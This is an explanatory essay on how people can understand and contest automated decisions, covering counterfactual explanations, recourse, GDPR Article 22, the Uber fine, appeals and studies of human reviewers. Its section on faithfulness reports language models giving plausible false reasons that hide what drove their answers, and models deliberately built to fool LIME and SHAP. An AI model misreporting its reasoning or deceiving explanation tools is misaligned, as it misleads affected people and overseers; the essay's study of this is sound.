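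Wachter and colleagues think an explanation should help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what they could change to get a better result next time. In 2017 they argued that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation. The Court of Justice has since held that it does contain one, and the explanation the Court suggested in CK's case is essentially a counterfactual, an account of how different data would have affected the result.

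The rejected applicant could receive several counterfactuals. A certificate would have raised her score to 7, and two more years of experience would have raised it to 6. One more year of experience and no career gap would also have raised it to 6. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering a varied selection, because the smallest change isn't always the most useful to know.

If she does have a certificate, she can see from the first of these that the employer's data is wrong. But suppose the job doesn't require a certificate, and the model favors applicants who have one only because past recruiters did. She would then learn from the explanation how to satisfy a bad rule, but not that the rule is bad. To challenge the rule, she would need evidence about whether people with certificates do the job better.

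### Advice a person can act on

She can't go back and remove her career gap, so that counterfactual is useless as advice. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by changing things within her control. They look for the easiest such change:

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = accept and a ∈ A(x)

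Here x is the person's current situation, a is a change to it, f is the model, and A(x) is the set of changes she could make. The cost term measures how hard each change would be. This applicant could, for example, get a certificate or work for two more years. Which is easier depends on the price of the course and her free time, and the employer may not know either.

Ustun and colleagues designed their method for models that add up weighted inputs, like this one, and for some sets of simple rules. It either finds the easiest change among those it considers or proves that none of them would work, typically in under a tenth of a second. Ordinary explanation methods can't prove this, because they can miss a change that would work. An employer could run the check on a sample of applicants before using a model, to see how many of those rejected would have no way to succeed.

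Even a model simple enough to print on one page may offer no recourse if it relies on something people can't change, such as age, or if its threshold is too high. If the employer raised its threshold from 6 to 8, a certificate would no longer be enough for our applicant, who would also need another year of experience. Ustun and colleagues accept that there can be good reasons to include facts people can't change, since these may make a model more accurate or harder to manipulate. A lack of recourse therefore doesn't prove that a decision was wrong.

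Recourse can also stop working when the model is retrained. Suppose the applicant takes the employer's advice and gets a certificate, but the employer retrains its model in the meantime. Because so many people now have certificates, having one is a weak predictor of who will do well, and its weight drops from 3 to 1. With the rest of her record unchanged, she scores 1 + 5 − 1 = 5, and the employer rejects her again even though she did what the explanation told her to do.

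*Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is a general problem. Even methods designed to give robust advice can fail over time unless the world stays the same, which the researchers consider unlikely. They propose taking predicted trends into account, which produced longer-lasting advice in simulations. This requires a reasonable forecast of how the data will change, which an employer may not have. More simply, the employer could honour its advice for a fixed period by also scoring returning applicants with the old model. It would then have to keep that model and accept some people whom the new one would reject.

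### Is the explanation true?

An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the result. CK had good reason to doubt the explanation she was given, because the information she received from Dun & Bradstreet, including a score, showed that her credit standing was very good, yet the phone company had rejected her as unable to pay €10 a month. The Court of Justice held that if the two results differed, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it had reached the one that led to her rejection.

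Developers can also deliberately build models that make attribution methods misleading. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built models that discriminated by race on real cases but not on the artificial cases these methods generate, so the explanations pointed to harmless inputs. Because the models were designed to deceive, the result doesn't show how often ordinary explanations are wrong, but a company under investigation might have a motive to use the same technique.

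Counterfactuals are easier to check, because anyone who can run the model can make the suggested change and see whether the decision changes. But each one describes only one comparison, so "With a certificate, you would have passed" can be true even if the model also penalises women.

With general language models, the explanation is often more text from the model, and there is good evidence that it can be false. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and justified it with plausible reasoning that almost never mentioned the pattern. On questions involving social stereotypes, they also defended stereotyped answers without mentioning the stereotype.

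Models trained to reason at length before answering are somewhat better at reporting what influenced their answers, but they are not reliable. In a 2025 experiment, researchers at Anthropic put hints about the answer into questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%. Those models are now old, and the questions were mostly exam-style problems, so the rates may not apply to a current model reading a CV. But in hiring tests by Castleman and colleagues, some models also gave false reasons for their choices.

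An employer can test a model's stated reason in the same way as a counterfactual. If the stated reason for a rejection is a missing certificate, the employer can add one to the CV and run the model again, several times if the output varies. If the score doesn't change, the certificate probably wasn't the reason. An employer that passes on the model's reasons without testing any of them risks giving applicants false reasons for their rejections.

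### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

There is much less evidence on whether explanations help affected people challenge errors. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, showed 267 people an invented loan decision with or without an explanation. Those who received an explanation thought the process informed them more fairly. But people who feel well informed may still be unable to find a mistake, and a convincing explanation of a wrong decision might persuade them not to appeal.

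A better experiment would give people a mix of correct and incorrect refusals, vary the explanation, and count how many of the errors they found. It should also count how many correct refusals they disputed, because if an explanation led everyone to appeal, they would challenge every error but waste a lot of time. Showing people their data too would probably help most with factual mistakes, because they know their own work history better than an employer does.

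### Uber drivers and the right to their data

The clearest examples of people using information rights successfully come from court cases. Six Uber drivers requested their data under the GDPR to learn how the company's systems assigned trips, set prices and used ratings. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber had to give them specified data and meaningful information about some of its automated decisions (Turki, 2026, *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*). Drivers for Ola, another ride-hailing company, won a similar ruling. The information became important to the drivers' claims.

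At present, people don't have to give a reason for requesting their data. In another 2023 case, the Court of Justice held that a patient could obtain his medical records even if he wanted them for a possible malpractice claim. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package proposed in November 2025, would let organisations resist requests made for purposes other than data protection, such as gathering evidence for an employment dispute.

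This proposal is separate from the AI Act amendments that took effect in July 2026. In August, Kowalski reported that it was still before the European Parliament and would probably need further negotiation. In mid-November, Turki described it as still under discussion.

The Commission says the package would reduce bureaucracy and estimates it could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Employers can reasonably object to searching years of records for a former employee who mainly wants leverage in a settlement. More than 100 civil society organisations oppose the package.

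A study for the European Trade Union Institute applied the proposed rules to four workplace cases that had led to successful claims or enforcement, including those against Uber and Ola. The researchers concluded that workers would find it harder to get similar results, because they might have to make narrower requests, fight refusals or pay for legal help. The institute represents workers' interests, and the study is a legal prediction about a text that may still change. But the concern seems justified, because a worker who suspects that software treated her unfairly usually wants the data to dispute what happened, and under the proposal her employer could use that as a reason to refuse.

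## How can a person get a decision changed?

Suppose an employer's model gives a job applicant a score of 4, below the threshold of 6, and the employer tells her that a certificate would have added 3 points. To get the rejection changed, she needs a ground of challenge, meaning a reason why the decision was wrong. She also needs someone who has a duty to consider it and the power to change the decision.

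### Four grounds of challenge

| Ground | What she might argue | Proof she needs |
|---|---|---|
| The input was wrong | She has the certificate, but the software that read her CV missed it | The certificate |
| The inference doesn't fit her | She has no certificate, but she taught the certificate course for two years | Evidence of her skills that the model didn't use |
| The model or threshold is unjustified | People without the certificate do the job just as well | Performance records for many people |
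| The employer had no authority to decide this way | The law required a person to consider her application, and nobody did | The law, and a record of who handled her application |

A wrong input is usually the easiest error to prove, because the applicant has the evidence and a recruiter can check it in minutes. The GDPR also gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. That right is less useful for challenging the score, which may accurately record what the model calculated even if it describes her badly.

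A person can show that an inference is wrong in their case without proving that the model is bad. A prediction that a patient will need 16.6 days of nursing care may be reasonable for most similar patients and wrong for one whose second illness has slowed her recovery. Her doctor's notes could show this. But the reviewer must consider facts that weren't among the model's inputs, since rerunning the model on the same inputs will normally give the same answer.

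An unjustified model is much harder for one person to prove. Suppose the applicant suspects that the model disadvantages women, and that it advances 50% of men and 35% of women. She knows one outcome, her own. Even if she could collect others, she would need those of about 84 men and 84 women before a gap of that size became significant at the usual 5% level:

z = 0.15 / √(0.425 × 0.575 × 2/84) ≈ 1.97

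She can't get these records by requesting her personal data, because they are about other people. Even if she had them, the employer could reply that the certificate matters for the job, and she would need performance records to answer. She also can't retrain the model to see whether an equally accurate one would have advanced her. Discrimination law helps by making the employer justify a practice, but only after she has found enough evidence of a disparity.

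It can be easy to prove that an organisation lacked the authority to make a decision, and the proof doesn't depend on whether the result was right. Deanna Amato's lawyers challenged her Robodebt debt by comparing the government's calculation with what the law required. But an organisation that loses on this ground can often make the decision again lawfully and reach the same result.

### From a corrected record to withdrawal

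The possible remedies range from changing one person's data to ending the use of the system:

| Remedy | What changes | Who can benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the record | One person's data | That person, if someone then decides again |
| Make a new decision | One outcome | That person |
| Reopen similar cases | Past outcomes with the same fault | People who never complained |
| Change the threshold or remove an input | The rule for future cases | Future applicants whom the old rule would have rejected |
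| Retrain with better data or a better label | The model | Future applicants, though some may get lower scores |
| Withdraw the system | How the organisation decides | People the system would have wrongly rejected |

If the applicant does have the certificate, correcting her record raises her score from 4 to 7, and she passes. The correction changes only an input to the model, which still adds 3 points for a certificate, whether or not certificates matter. The CV-reading software may still miss the next applicant's certificate.

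A rejected applicant's corrected record may later become training data, but it will have little influence on the model. Suppose 300 of 400 past employees with certificates did well, or 75%. Adding one more who did well makes it 301 of 401, or 75.06%. Retraining can even preserve the mistake if the employer hires her after a challenge but leaves the original "rejected" in its records, because the next model will learn from a decision that the employer has reversed.

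An internal reviewer can normally change only the case in front of her. Changes that affect other cases tend to require a senior manager, a regulator or a court. Under the GDPR, data protection authorities can order an organisation to change how it uses personal data or to stop using it. The UK Home Office withdrew its visa-sorting tool after campaigners took legal action, a result no single applicant could have achieved by appealing a refusal.

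A narrower remedy is sometimes better than a wider one. For example, if faulty CV-reading software caused the rejection, it makes more sense to repair that software and reopen the affected cases than to retrain a model that was scoring correctly.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The main European rule on challenging automated decisions is Article 22 of the GDPR. Rijo traces the idea behind it to a 1978 French law that barred courts from judging a person's behaviour solely by automated processing.

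Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a decision about a person that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. A recital gives two examples: software that turns down an online loan request, and online recruitment in which no person intervenes. An employer whose software rejects every applicant who scores below 6 would therefore have to comply.

Such a decision is allowed in only three situations:

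- It is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

Consent is a doubtful basis in hiring, because an applicant who must agree to be considered has little real choice. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. It can use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, in an automated decision only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest.

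European regulators read the right "not to be subject to" these decisions as a prohibition, although the wording could suggest that organisations may make them until someone objects. On the regulators' reading, an employer without a valid exception breaks the law with every automatic rejection, even if the applicant never complains.

Article 22 has two large gaps for someone who wants a different result. It doesn't specify when a challenge should succeed, so an employer can reconsider an application and reject it again. The right to contest also doesn't apply if a recruiter was meaningfully involved in the rejection, even if she gave an automated score a lot of weight.

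### When a score is the decision

The SCHUFA case partly closes the second gap. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA, the credit bureau that had scored her, for information about the score. SCHUFA told her the score and how its method worked in general, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

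The Court of Justice ruled that a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, partly because the bank in the case refused a loan almost every time the score was low. The Court was also concerned that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA, which calculated the score, would not have to explain it, and the bank usually couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

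Under the ruling, a credit bureau in this position needs one of the three exceptions for its own scoring. The same reasoning could apply to a company that supplies scores to employers, if those employers rarely interview anyone with a low score. It is less clear whether it applies when a low score leads to rejection in, say, 70% of cases, since "strongly" has no fixed percentage.

### Uber's automatic deactivations

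The largest penalty under Article 22 is the €824,990,000 fine on Uber that the Dutch data protection authority announced on 21 August 2026. *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary published by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), describes the case. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it flagged suspected fraud or when customers' ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated them if low ratings persisted. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were inactive.

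The authority found that Uber had made these decisions without human involvement and had not told drivers enough about them. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being". The fine was about 1.9% of Uber's 2025 worldwide turnover, against a legal maximum of 4%.

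The official summary says the incidents occurred between 2018 and 2022, while *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) gives 2020 to 2022. Uber has appealed, and no court has made a final ruling. The company told Reuters, "We strongly disagree with this decision and disproportionate fine." Uber says its current policies include human review and let drivers contest a suspension, and that it no longer uses automated systems alone to deactivate accounts permanently. The authority also says the violations have stopped.

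Conventional software can breach Article 22 just as a learned system can. Suppose a programmer writes a rule that deactivates any driver whose average rating falls below 4.6. Anyone can understand the rule, but it still takes away a driver's income with no person involved. A model that predicts which drivers will annoy customers would raise the same legal problem. A driver would find it harder to challenge the model's decision as unjustified, but would need the same proof in either case to argue that nobody reviewed the decision.

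### The UK and California

The UK has moved away from prohibiting significant automated decisions. Rijo reports that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make such decisions if they provide safeguards, and stricter limits apply when a decision relies on sensitive data.

A UK employer can let software reject applicants without showing that automation is necessary for a contract or getting the applicants' explicit consent. The employer must give applicants information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. This is simpler for employers but shifts more of the work to applicants. If an applicant doesn't respond to an automatic rejection, the employer can lawfully leave it without human review.

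California's rules on automated decision-making technology apply from 1 January 2027. Businesses covered by the state's privacy law must notify people before using such technology for significant decisions, such as those about hiring, lending or housing. People can generally opt out, and the business must then decide their case another way. But a business does not have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision.

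In hiring, an employer also needn't offer an opt-out if it uses the technology only to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and the technology works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. An applicant who doubts that it works again faces the difficulty of needing evidence about other people. Like Article 22, the California rules don't cover many systems that advise a person who makes the decision.

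| | EU today | UK since February 2026 | California from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Permitted with safeguards | Permitted with advance notice |
| Main protection for the person | Human intervention and a right to contest, if the basis is contract or consent | Human intervention and a right to contest | An opt-out, or in some cases an appeal to a person |
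| Someone who does nothing | Still protected if no exception applies | Keeps the automated result | Keeps the automated result |

### The proposal to amend Article 22

The Digital Omnibus, the European Commission's pending package of changes to data law, would make it easier to automate decisions in the EU too. It would rewrite Article 22 as a list of circumstances in which an automated decision is allowed. It would also specify that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it.

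The change would settle uncertainty about what "necessary" means in the contract exception. A person could in principle decide almost any loan application, so on a strict reading lenders could hardly ever rely on the exception. But EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the change would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions and greatly expand organisations' discretion.

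Member state governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, resisted part of the plan. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed that an early compromise appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. Businesses that wanted more automation were less pleased. *Digitaler Omnibus DSGVO* (2026), a letter in the German parliament's lobbying register, complains that the Council's second compromise was practically no different from the existing article.

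The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a June draft, again frames Article 22 as a person's right not to be subject to an automated decision. But its explanatory text keeps the Commission's point that an organisation may automate a decision even if a person could have made it. If several automated methods are equally effective, the organisation should choose the least intrusive. The draft therefore addresses EDRi's objection to the form of the rule better than its objection about necessity.

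The June draft also softens the Commission's plan to let organisations resist requests for personal data made for other purposes. An organisation could instead refuse a request if it could show that the request was made with abusive intent. This wording would better protect a worker who wants her data to contest a decision, though a dispute over what counts as abusive could still delay her.

National ambassadors agreed the Council's position on 21 October 2026, two weeks after failing to do so, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). Further compromises followed the June draft, so the final wording on Article 22 may differ. Article 22 doesn't seem to have been a main point of dispute. White's summary of the agreement, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, concentrates on personal data, AI training, cookies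 and cybersecurity incident reporting, and doesn't mention automated decisions.

The GDPR has not changed yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and that the European Parliament is expected to adopt its own in February. The two institutions must then negotiate a common text. Members of the Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, so an employer would be unwise to plan on the Commission's version.

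### Kaminski and Urban's right to contest

The US law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue for a general right to contest AI decisions in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021). They note that American proposals for regulating AI focused mostly on supervising whole systems in advance, for instance through audits and impact assessments. They want to add an individual right modelled on due process, the principle that a government must give people a fair hearing before it takes something important from them.

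Letting people contest decisions can make them more accurate, since the affected person often knows facts that the organisation doesn't. Due process also matters even when it doesn't change the outcome, because people are entitled to be heard when someone decides something important about them. And an organisation that may have to defend its decisions has a reason to keep records and make decisions it can explain. These arguments were developed for governments, but a private insurer or employer can now do comparable harm.

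Kaminski and Urban distinguish four types of procedure, based on two choices. Lawmakers can write detailed steps or set a general duty. They can also create only a procedure, or add a substantive right that determines who should win. Existing laws illustrate each combination:

| | Procedure only | Procedure with a substantive right |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed steps | US copyright takedowns: a website removes material after a complaint and can restore it after a counter-notice | US credit-card disputes: the bank must investigate by a deadline and correct billing errors |
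| General duty | Article 22: the person may contest the decision | The EU's right to be forgotten: a search engine must weigh privacy against the public interest |

Rules that set out detailed steps are easier to follow and to enforce across millions of cases, but people can exploit them. For example, a false copyright complaint can keep lawful material offline for about two weeks even if its owner objects at once. A general duty suits more kinds of decision, but it lets the organisation design the procedure for challenging its own decisions.

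The credit-card rules let a cardholder withhold the disputed amount while the bank investigates, so the bank gains nothing from delay. Similar rules would help with many automated decisions. In nursing care, an insurer would have to keep paying until a reviewer had decided the appeal. The insurer would pay for some unnecessary days, but a patient with a good case wouldn't have to leave because she couldn't afford to wait. This doesn't work for hiring, because an employer can't keep a vacancy open indefinitely, so a short deadline would probably help an applicant more.

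### Few people appeal

The most serious practical objection to relying on appeals is that most people accept a refusal. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 1,000 claims. If 12% of those patients appeal and 80% of the appeals succeed, roughly the rates for Medicare Advantage, the insurer corrects 96 errors and leaves 904 uncorrected.

Better notices, simple forms and free appeals would raise the 12%, but probably nowhere near 100%. More usefully, one successful appeal can lead to corrections in other cases. Suppose 30 of the 96 successful appeals involved the same missing billing code. If the fault is equally common among people who didn't appeal, a search of the insurer's records would find about 280 more cases. For this to work, staff must record why each appeal succeeded, and someone must have the authority to reopen cases that nobody has challenged.

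Appeals also favour people with time, money, confidence and a good command of the language. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 100 people in each of two groups, and 20% of one group appeal but only 5% of the other. If 80% of the appeals succeed, 84 errors remain in the first group and 96 in the second. If the organisation then retrains the model on the corrected records, it may carry this difference into the next version.

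A right to contest could therefore make outcomes less equal even while it reduces the total number of errors. That is a good reason to improve access to appeals and check who uses them. Abolishing appeals would harm the 20 people whose refusals were reversed in this example and benefit nobody. Reopening similar cases also helps, because it doesn't depend on each person's persistence.

### Collective complaints

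Handling cases one at a time can also hide a pattern. A reviewer who restores one driver's account may reasonably think the software made an isolated mistake. If ten reviewers each correct a few such accounts and nobody compares the cases, the company can keep using the faulty rule and describe its appeals process as a success.

The GDPR partly helps by allowing non-profit organisations to complain on people's behalf. The Uber case began when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, took complaints from 171 drivers to the French data protection authority. The case then passed to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. Because so many drivers gave similar accounts, the Dutch authority could investigate Uber's general practice without deciding whether each driver had committed fraud. The same complaints had already led to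 fines of €10 million and €290 million on Uber for other breaches of data protection law.

But collective complaints are slow. About four years passed between the last incidents and the latest fine, and the appeal will add to that. A fine also doesn't repay the drivers' lost income, so they would have to claim compensation separately.

Unlike many people, the drivers knew what had happened to them. A driver notices when her account stops working, and can find others with the same problem. If the software ranks an applicant 60th and nobody opens her application, she has no rejection letter to compare with anyone else's, and a campaign group would struggle to find her. To discover that cases like hers have a common cause, a regulator or auditor would have to examine the employer's rankings without waiting for a complaint.

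## Do human reviewers catch the system's errors?

Most people who receive a wrong decision never challenge it. A reviewer who checks each recommendation before it takes effect could protect them, and many laws rely on a recruiter, doctor or border official to do this. But reviewers also make mistakes, and sometimes turn a correct recommendation into a wrong decision.

### When review adds errors

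Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and 50 are wrong. A good model can be this accurate on a fairly easy task. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, picked the better-qualified applicant in 96% of the CV pairs that Castleman and colleagues gave it. A reviewer who checks all 1,000 recommendations corrects 60% of the wrong ones, which removes 30 errors, but she also overrides 5% of the 950 correct ones, which adds about 47. She has caught most of the system's errors, but the organisation ends up with about 67 wrong decisions instead of 50.

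Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and m the share of correct recommendations that she mistakenly overrides. Review reduces the number of errors only if ce is greater than m(1 − e), which means:

m < c × e / (1 − e)

In the example, the limit is 0.6 × 0.05 / 0.95, or about 3.2%, which is 30 of the 950 correct recommendations. If she overrides more than that, her review adds more errors than it removes. More than half of her overrides have to be right for the review to help, and only 39% are.

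The limit becomes stricter as the system improves:

| System's error rate | Most correct recommendations a reviewer can override, if she catches 60% of errors |
|---|---|
| 20% | 15% |
| 5% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 0.6% |

This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they often aren't. If the 1,000 recommendations are denials of nursing care, the reviewer restores care to 30 patients who were entitled to it and approves care for 47 who weren't. Many people would accept the 47 mistaken approvals to restore care to the 30.

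A bad reviewer at the border can look good if clearing a dangerous traveller counts as no worse an error than flagging a harmless one. Suppose a system flags 600 travellers and 500 of the flags are wrong, roughly the share that reviewers of EU air-passenger data reject. An official who clears 300 of the harmless travellers and all 100 of the dangerous ones has reduced the number of errors from 500 to 300.

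Psychologists describe two opposite errors that reviewers make. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output without enough checking, lowers c. A reviewer may overlook a problem because the system raised no alert, or act on bad advice despite evidence against it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject useful advice, often after seeing the system make a mistake, and it raises m.

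Police in London showed automation bias when they used live facial recognition. Officers judged the system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were, according to *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021).

### Screening CVs with a biased adviser

For *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues recruited 575 people in the United States to screen CVs for 16 occupations, and 528 of them produced usable data. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified. Two of these were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was clearly unsuitable, and anyone who avoided that candidate had to choose two people from one racial group and one from the other.

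Participants did the first round alone and then saw recommendations from a simulated AI. The researchers based its moderate bias on how three real language models had ranked similar CVs, and also tested extreme bias. These are the results for well-paid jobs:

| AI's recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
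| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Only White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Only the other group | 0% | 9% |

Participants copied the AI's bias almost exactly when it was moderate and resisted it only slightly when it was extreme. Even those who thought the advice was poor followed it. When the AI recommended only non-White candidates for well-paid jobs, these participants were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates than when they had no advice.

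Participants who followed the advice didn't choose a worse candidate, because the four were about equally qualified, and no one could have recognised a moderate bias from a single shortlist. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reviewers pass on a bias that shows up only across many cases. It is weaker evidence about whether they would notice the AI recommending someone unqualified, because the AI never did. Participants still chose the unsuitable candidate in 15% of rounds, and the researchers left those rounds out of the analysis. They also discarded some later rounds because of an error in the recommendations, which left 1,526 rounds.

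### Professionals who mostly ignored the advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre got a different result with professionals. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose between two applicants 12 times.

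The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a sum of money to return to a lender. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. One group had no AI, another had a "fair" model that didn't use gender or nationality, and a third had a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate.

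The warning made no detectable difference, since participants were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. They followed the advice only 55% of the time, according to a conference abstract by Gaudeul and colleagues, and choosing between two applicants at random would match the model's advice half the time. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. However, the researchers didn't test their models on a separate set of applicants, so the advice may have been less reliable than it seemed.

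The advice still affected which applicants participants chose. Without AI, participants somewhat favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model they favoured men. The fair model did not remove their preference for German applicants. Participants' own preferences influenced their choices about as much with AI as without it.

The European Commission (2025) concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment clearly supports the first part. Whether it supports the second depends on what human oversight is compared with. The generic model made the professionals' choices less favourable to women than they would have been without a model. But the professionals ignored the model so often that women would probably have done even worse if it had made every choice itself.

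### Judges and risk scores

Criminal courts provide the most evidence on how experienced officials use predictions. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. In one of the older laboratory studies, a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, people who saw an algorithm's risk scores made better predictions than people who didn't, but their adjustments to the scores made their predictions less accurate than the algorithm's own. The scores also affected predictions about high-risk Black and White defendants differently.

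Real judges are harder to study, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. In the first randomised trial in a court, judges saw the recommendations of a tool called the Public Safety Assessment in some of the 1,891 cases but not in others. When shown the recommendations, they followed them 70% of the time. Their rates of false positives and false negatives did not differ significantly between cases with and without the recommendations.

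The tool's advice may not have been good, so the judges may not be at fault for making little use of it. An analysis of the same trial found that the tool's recommendations were wrong more often than the decisions of judges working alone, and that it recommended cash bail too often. Giving judges the recommendations made little difference to the outcome, so the result doesn't show that judges are good at catching errors or that they ruin accurate predictions.

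Other studies looked at which recommendations judges reject. Judges in Virginia, who receive risk scores for sentencing, tended to depart from the advice in favour of defendants who were married or employed. When they departed from it for Black defendants, the sentences tended to be longer. Green cites evidence from several parts of the United States that judges often overrode recommendations to release people, which kept more people in jail.

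Some judges beat the algorithm. In a study of 62 judges, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that the successful ones seemed to make better use of facts that the tool didn't have. They were less likely to release defendants who faced violent charges or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The less successful judges also used extra information, but badly. They were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is not a very useful predictor of misconduct. This explanation is tentative because the study included so few judges.

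Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find little evidence that judges rely too much on these tools. In Virginia, the tools' recommendations lost influence over time. This suggests that automation bias doesn't affect everyone, but judges are unusually independent. An insurance reviewer whose employer sets her targets may find it harder to ignore the software.

### A faulty score at a child-welfare hotline

The best evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare hotline staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a model scored each report from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, the system labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

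The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed the model some wrong inputs, so staff had seen scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this fault to compare the scores staff saw with those they should have seen. Its data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the model's introduction.

Staff were good at spotting scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the families whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the others. Social workers then opened a case for more than half of the investigated families in the first group and 15% in the second, so staff seem to have been right to investigate. Even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low, staff investigated high-risk families about as often as if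 the score had been correct.

The reviewers were much worse at rejecting scores that were too high. They rejected the label and did not investigate in 43% of the cases wrongly labelled mandatory, compared with 34% of all cases labelled mandatory. That is better than following the system blindly, but 57% of families with a wrong label still faced an investigation.

The study also defines error narrowly. A score counted as wrong if it differed from what the model would have calculated with the correct inputs, which were usually in the county's records. Correct inputs don't help reviewers notice a badly chosen label, and doctors did little to make up for the one in the health-cost algorithm.

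### Why some reviewers do better

The hotline staff had information that the faulty model lacked. They had heard the call, and they could look up the family's history. In the European experiment, the professionals saw only the characteristics the models used, so they could weigh those facts differently but had little basis for knowing when a model was wrong. A recruiter who sees a score and a summary generated by the same software is in a similar position.

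The hotline staff had learned to read the records before they had the model, and that experience probably helped too. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well, since they might never learn to judge a case without looking at the score first.

Reviewers also need time. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research showing that time pressure and complex tasks make people rely more on automated advice. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) provides encouraging evidence from a real recruitment platform. Recruiters who searched a CV database produced lists that were fairer by gender than those from automatic matching alone, and more deliberation led to fairer results. This finding is about gender fairness and doesn't establish that the recruiters also chose better candidates.

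For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. Faas and colleagues point out that reviewers have to be motivated as well as informed, and a job that is mostly confirming correct answers gives them little reason to stay alert.

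Without feedback, reviewers can't find out which of their overrides were mistakes. In interviews, the European professionals complained about the lack of feedback and wanted clearer guidance on when to override. In hiring, the problem is partly unavoidable because a recruiter never sees how a rejected applicant would have performed. Feedback may not be enough, though. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard bad recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

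Finally, reviewers bring their own biases. A recruiter who prefers German applicants can still favour them by overriding a model that ignores nationality. An auditor would miss this by testing only the model, and would need to compare its recommendations with the final decisions.

### From the laboratory to the office

Wilson and colleagues gave participants about a minute for each qualified CV. Real recruiters may be faster. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) cites a study in which recruiters for software engineering jobs spent a median of 31 seconds on each CV. Cigna's doctors reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each payment denial, far less time than any of these experiments allowed.

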